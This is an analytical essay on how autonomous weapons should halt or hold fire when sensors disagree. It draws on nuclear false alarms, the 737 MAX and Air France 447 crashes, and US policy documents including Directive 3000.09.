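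Cases in which a crew held fire can support the opposite lesson. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew had tracked the aircraft but not fired at it. Investigators of that attack looked for neglected signs of danger, rather than the neglected signs of innocence sought by those studying the Vincennes. A rule based only on mistaken shootdowns would tend to make a weapon hold fire too readily, while relying only on cases like the Stark would tend to have the opposite effect.

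Recorded sensor data offer a way to avoid this problem. Investigators used the Vincennes recordings to reconstruct what the ship had measured, and a navy could do the same with recordings from routine tracking and successful engagements. Engineers could then count how often sources disagreed when nothing went wrong. They would also need to include engagements that crews called off, and to check each aircraft's true identity against a source that the crew's labels hadn't influenced.

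## Using disagreement to stop an engagement

A designer can base a firing rule on disagreement between sources in two ways. Under a contradiction rule, the weapon holds fire when two sources give incompatible information about the same object. Under a confirmation rule, it fires only when at least two independent sources identify the object as a valid target. The rules differ only when one source gives no information about the object, in which case the confirmation rule prevents firing and the contradiction rule does not.

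Suppose a radar classifier has labelled an aircraft hostile and a camera is the second source.

| What the camera reports | Contradiction rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| An airliner | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Nothing, in clear air where it should see the aircraft | Hold fire, if the software counts the miss as a report | Hold fire |
| Nothing, because cloud or smoke blocks the view | Fire | Hold fire |
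| A hostile aircraft, correctly | Fire | Fire |
| A hostile aircraft, because the same decoy fooled both sensors | Fire | Fire |

The case where the camera gives no label matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the camera correctly labels 95 per cent of the aircraft it can see, whether or not the radar labelled them correctly. The next table shows how often the weapon fires at two kinds of aircraft that the radar has labelled hostile.

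| | Camera can see 70% of the time | Camera can see 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rule, real attackers | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Contradiction rule, mislabelled harmless aircraft | 33.5% | 90.5% |
| Confirmation rule, real attackers | 66.5% | 9.5% |
| Confirmation rule, mislabelled harmless aircraft | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Blinding the camera therefore removes almost all the protection that the contradiction rule gives harmless aircraft. Under the confirmation rule, it almost stops the weapon from defending anyone. Neither rule helps when the sensors agree but are wrong.

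### Early-warning false alarms

Nuclear early-warning systems use sensors that work on different physical principles to check each other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the American version. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. A heat source on the ground may cause a false satellite detection, but it won't produce a radar track.

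On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, reported a large Soviet attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites, which could detect a Soviet launch almost anywhere on Earth, showed any sign of an attack.

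A faulty chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the numbers of attacking missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, then to 2,020 a few minutes later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Defense Secretary to President Carter.

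Again, the satellites and radars showed nothing. Their readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's count, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. They also noticed that different command posts were displaying different numbers and that the supposed attack followed no logical pattern.

SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because its duty officer had instructions to do so at any indication of an attack. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again. SAC then changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the data directly from the sensors with the version NORAD had processed.

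That comparison was possible only for some sensors. SAC received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but data from the other radars came only through NORAD. A weapon that receives only finished tracks has the same limitation, because it can't distinguish sensor errors from processing errors.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how long confirmation can take. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Soviet ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection was at first no evidence either way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without waiting for the radars. They never detected any missiles, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

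These systems filtered alarms in stages. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, and none reached the final one, which would have included the president. SAC could respond to a single doubtful source because starting an engine is easy to reverse. Similarly, a weapon could turn its sensors towards an object, or warn its operator, on evidence that would not justify firing.

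The false alarms don't show that confirmation would work in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled an attack that followed a burst of stray data. The Defense Secretary worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

### The 737 MAX and Air France 447

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors. Its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too large, used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, after its left sensor read about 75 degrees and its right about 15.

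The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the redesigned software in November 2020. The flight computers now compare the two sensors and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if the difference is too large. They don't have to identify which sensor is wrong. Boeing gave the threshold as 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted, so the gap on either flight would have disabled MCAS.

Boeing also limited what MCAS can do when the sensors agree. The software now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. This limits the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way. A weapon could similarly be limited to a set number of shots before a person must approve more. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a failing autonomous weapon could otherwise keep attacking the wrong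 targets until it runs out of ammunition.

Switching MCAS off is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But a halt can leave people with a harder task, as it did on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, which was the correct response to unreliable data, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection.

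Usable airspeed readings returned within about a minute. But one pilot had pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The cockpit warnings and displays made the crew's task harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The flight director, a set of bars that shows pilots where to point the nose, also disappeared and came back several times. French investigators thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling up, and they recommended reviewing when such guidance should return after a failure.

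A weapon that stops because its sensors disagree can leave its operator too little time to assess the target. If a ship's defences pass an unresolved target to an operator ten seconds before impact, the operator has to work out what went wrong and decide whether to fire in less time than the software has already used. The designer therefore has to choose what the weapon does after it stops. A loitering munition can circle or fly away, but a ship under attack risks being hit while it waits for better evidence.

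### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

The directive doesn't mention disagreement between sensors. A commander could make agreement one of the constraints, for example by requiring both radar and infrared data to support a target's identity. A contradiction would then trigger the duty to stop or ask. Without this constraint, a weapon could fire at the right time and in the right area while its sensors contradicted each other, and the clause on engagement limits wouldn't clearly forbid it.

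The directive also defines failure to include a perceived loss of function, and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. It requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failure, but adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. A designer can therefore use the directive to justify a halt rule, but not one so sensitive that the weapon becomes useless.

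DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers testing. Testers must:

- use simulation alongside live systems to explore failures and see how the weapon performs in degraded states;
- plan for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits;
- consider how an enemy could attack the system's data, model and sensing;
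- collect data on how well the system uses its sensors and data feeds to perceive its surroundings;
- support monitoring of the fielded system, which may include automatic alerts or disengagement and a return to a safer mode.

The manual doesn't mention sensor disagreement either. The closest it comes is "differential testing", a way to test systems by comparing the outputs of similar implementations and treating inconsistencies as signs of a fault. This method doesn't cover what a fielded weapon should do when its radar and camera disagree. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

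Testers could still apply these requirements to a halt rule. They could shift a radar's bearings by a known angle, delay its data or feed the same false track to two sources, then record whether the weapon stops and how long it takes. They would also need trials with working sensors to measure how often the rule stops a legitimate shot.

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of how they select targets, and it would set up a repository of failures and near misses. If those records included sensor disagreements, they could supply some of the evidence that accident reports leave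 out.

### Losing and regaining permission to fire

A halt rule also has to specify when the weapon may fire again. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon lose permission to fire as soon as a required condition fails, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for a time. Depending on the mission, the weapon might also need independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator.

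His proposal has four parts:

1. Designers specify what evidence each action needs, so that tracking a target might require less than firing at it.
2. The weapon loses permission immediately but regains it slowly.
3. Each new permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
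4. Testers attack the recovery process itself, for example with pulses of jamming, and record when the weapon gains and loses permission.

The example of a ship's radar and infrared sensor shows why a weapon should be slow to regain permission to engage. Suppose the radar has a steady error of 12 milliradians and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations. Noise hides the error in about 17 per cent of comparisons. If one comparison below the threshold restores permission, a weapon that makes ten comparisons a second will regain it after about 0.6 seconds on average, with the radar still faulty. If the weapon needs five such comparisons in a row, the average wait rises to about 14 minutes. When both sensors are working, the first five comparisons all fall below the threshold almost 99 per cent of the time, so the weapon usually regains permission in half a second.

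Those figures are for independent noise and a steady fault. An enemy could instead jam in pulses, leaving half-second gaps in which the weapon regains permission to engage. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. The recovery period therefore has to be longer than the gaps an enemy can exploit, or the weapon needs evidence from a source that the jamming doesn't affect.

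If the alarm is too sensitive, immediately withdrawing permission to fire will often stop the weapon unnecessarily. In the same example, noise alone crosses a three-sigma threshold about every 37 seconds. If each false alarm stops the weapon until ten seconds have passed without another, the weapon will be unable to fire about a quarter of the time. A four-sigma threshold reduces this to less than 1 per cent but misses more faults. "Immediately" should therefore mean as soon as a tested alarm sounds, which may take several comparisons.

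Oktenli doesn't report a trial of his proposal or set a recovery time. He argues that the right rule depends on the mission, and that a munition near civilians should follow a different rule from a short-range defence under mass attack.

### The jamming objection

If a weapon stops when its evidence deteriorates, an enemy could jam its sensors continuously and attack in safety. Oktenli answers that the enemy will jam the sensors anyway, and that leaving the weapon free to fire doesn't improve its evidence. He suggests the weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. It might still navigate, follow a target, pass on data or return to a safe area. It could also keep permission to attack certain types of target if several of its own sensors still identified them.

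The objection is stronger against a confirmation rule than against a contradiction rule. To stop the weapon under a confirmation rule, the enemy only has to blind the second sensor. Under a contradiction rule, a blinded sensor doesn't stop the weapon, so the enemy has to make a sensor report something false, which is usually harder. But every extra source gives the enemy another chance to create a contradiction. A majority vote among three sources would require the enemy to falsify two of them.

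Oktenli's reply works well for a munition searching for a target, because the munition can often return later. It is weak for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, because being able to navigate and pass on data won't save the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 3 kilometres during a ten-second recovery period. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a saturation attack, which sends more missiles than the defence can easily handle, needs a different recovery rule, but doesn't say what that rule should be.

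A simple calculation shows why the rules should differ. Let *A* be the loss if a real attacker gets through and *W* the loss if the weapon fires at something harmless. If a shot would stop the attacker, firing causes less expected loss when the probability that the target is an attacker is greater than

W ÷ (W + A)

If a missile that gets through would do ten times as much harm as a wrong shot, a ship's gun should fire when the probability that its target is a missile is above about 9 per cent. For a loitering munition, a missed opportunity might do only a twentieth as much harm as a wrong strike, so the threshold is about 95 per cent. A contradiction between sensors that lowers the probability of a correct target from 97 to 50 per cent should therefore stop the munition but not the gun.

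If the doubtful object could be an airliner, the loss from a wrong shot might be as large as the loss from a missile hit, and the probability of a missile needed to justify firing would rise to 50 per cent. The urgency of missile defence doesn't justify assuming that the object is a missile. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two returning fighters for missiles. A ship's software should check the object's speed, height and course with sensors that still work, and be able to reject the "missile" classification if those measurements contradict it.

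The ship can also turn, launch decoys or jam the missile's seeker while it tries to resolve the contradiction. These defences do little harm if the alarm is false, but the ship would still need a gun if they failed. Commanders would therefore have to decide beforehand how much disagreement between sensors to accept, and for which area and period.

US policy already treats these defences differently. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they select only materiel targets, such as missiles, and defend crewed platforms or occupied bases locally against urgent or saturation attacks. Exempt weapons must still stop the engagement or ask an operator when they can't stay within their limits.

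### What the operator needs to see

Scharre describes human approval of each engagement as a natural fail-safe, because a person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. He notes that a person who only supervises needs time to understand what has gone wrong and choose a response. An automatic halt can give the operator that time, but only if the display shows what the problem is.

A message such as "engagement suspended" isn't enough. The operator needs to know:

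- **Which sources conflict, and over what.** "Radar: hostile; IFF: friend" calls for a different check from two radars that disagree about a bearing. The display should show the original reports, because a combined label can hide the conflict.
- **Since when.** A conflict that began when two aircraft crossed suggests a wrong association, and one that began when a data link reconnected suggests an old or misplaced track. The age of each report matters too, since an outdated friendly reply can look current.
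- **Which sources are known to be degraded.** A faulty IFF system, like the Gettysburg's, should appear as unavailable, and the warning has to stay visible when a new shift takes over.
- **What the weapon will do next.** The operator needs to know whether it will stay halted, resume by itself or wait for approval, and how much time is left to decide.

Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on system status but doesn't list these items. The aircraft and early-warning cases show why they matter. As delivered, most 737 MAXs warned pilots that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not. In 1980, NORAD officers couldn't see what their computers were sending to other command posts, so when SAC called to ask about an attack on its screens, theirs showed none. NORAD later added a display of the outgoing messages.
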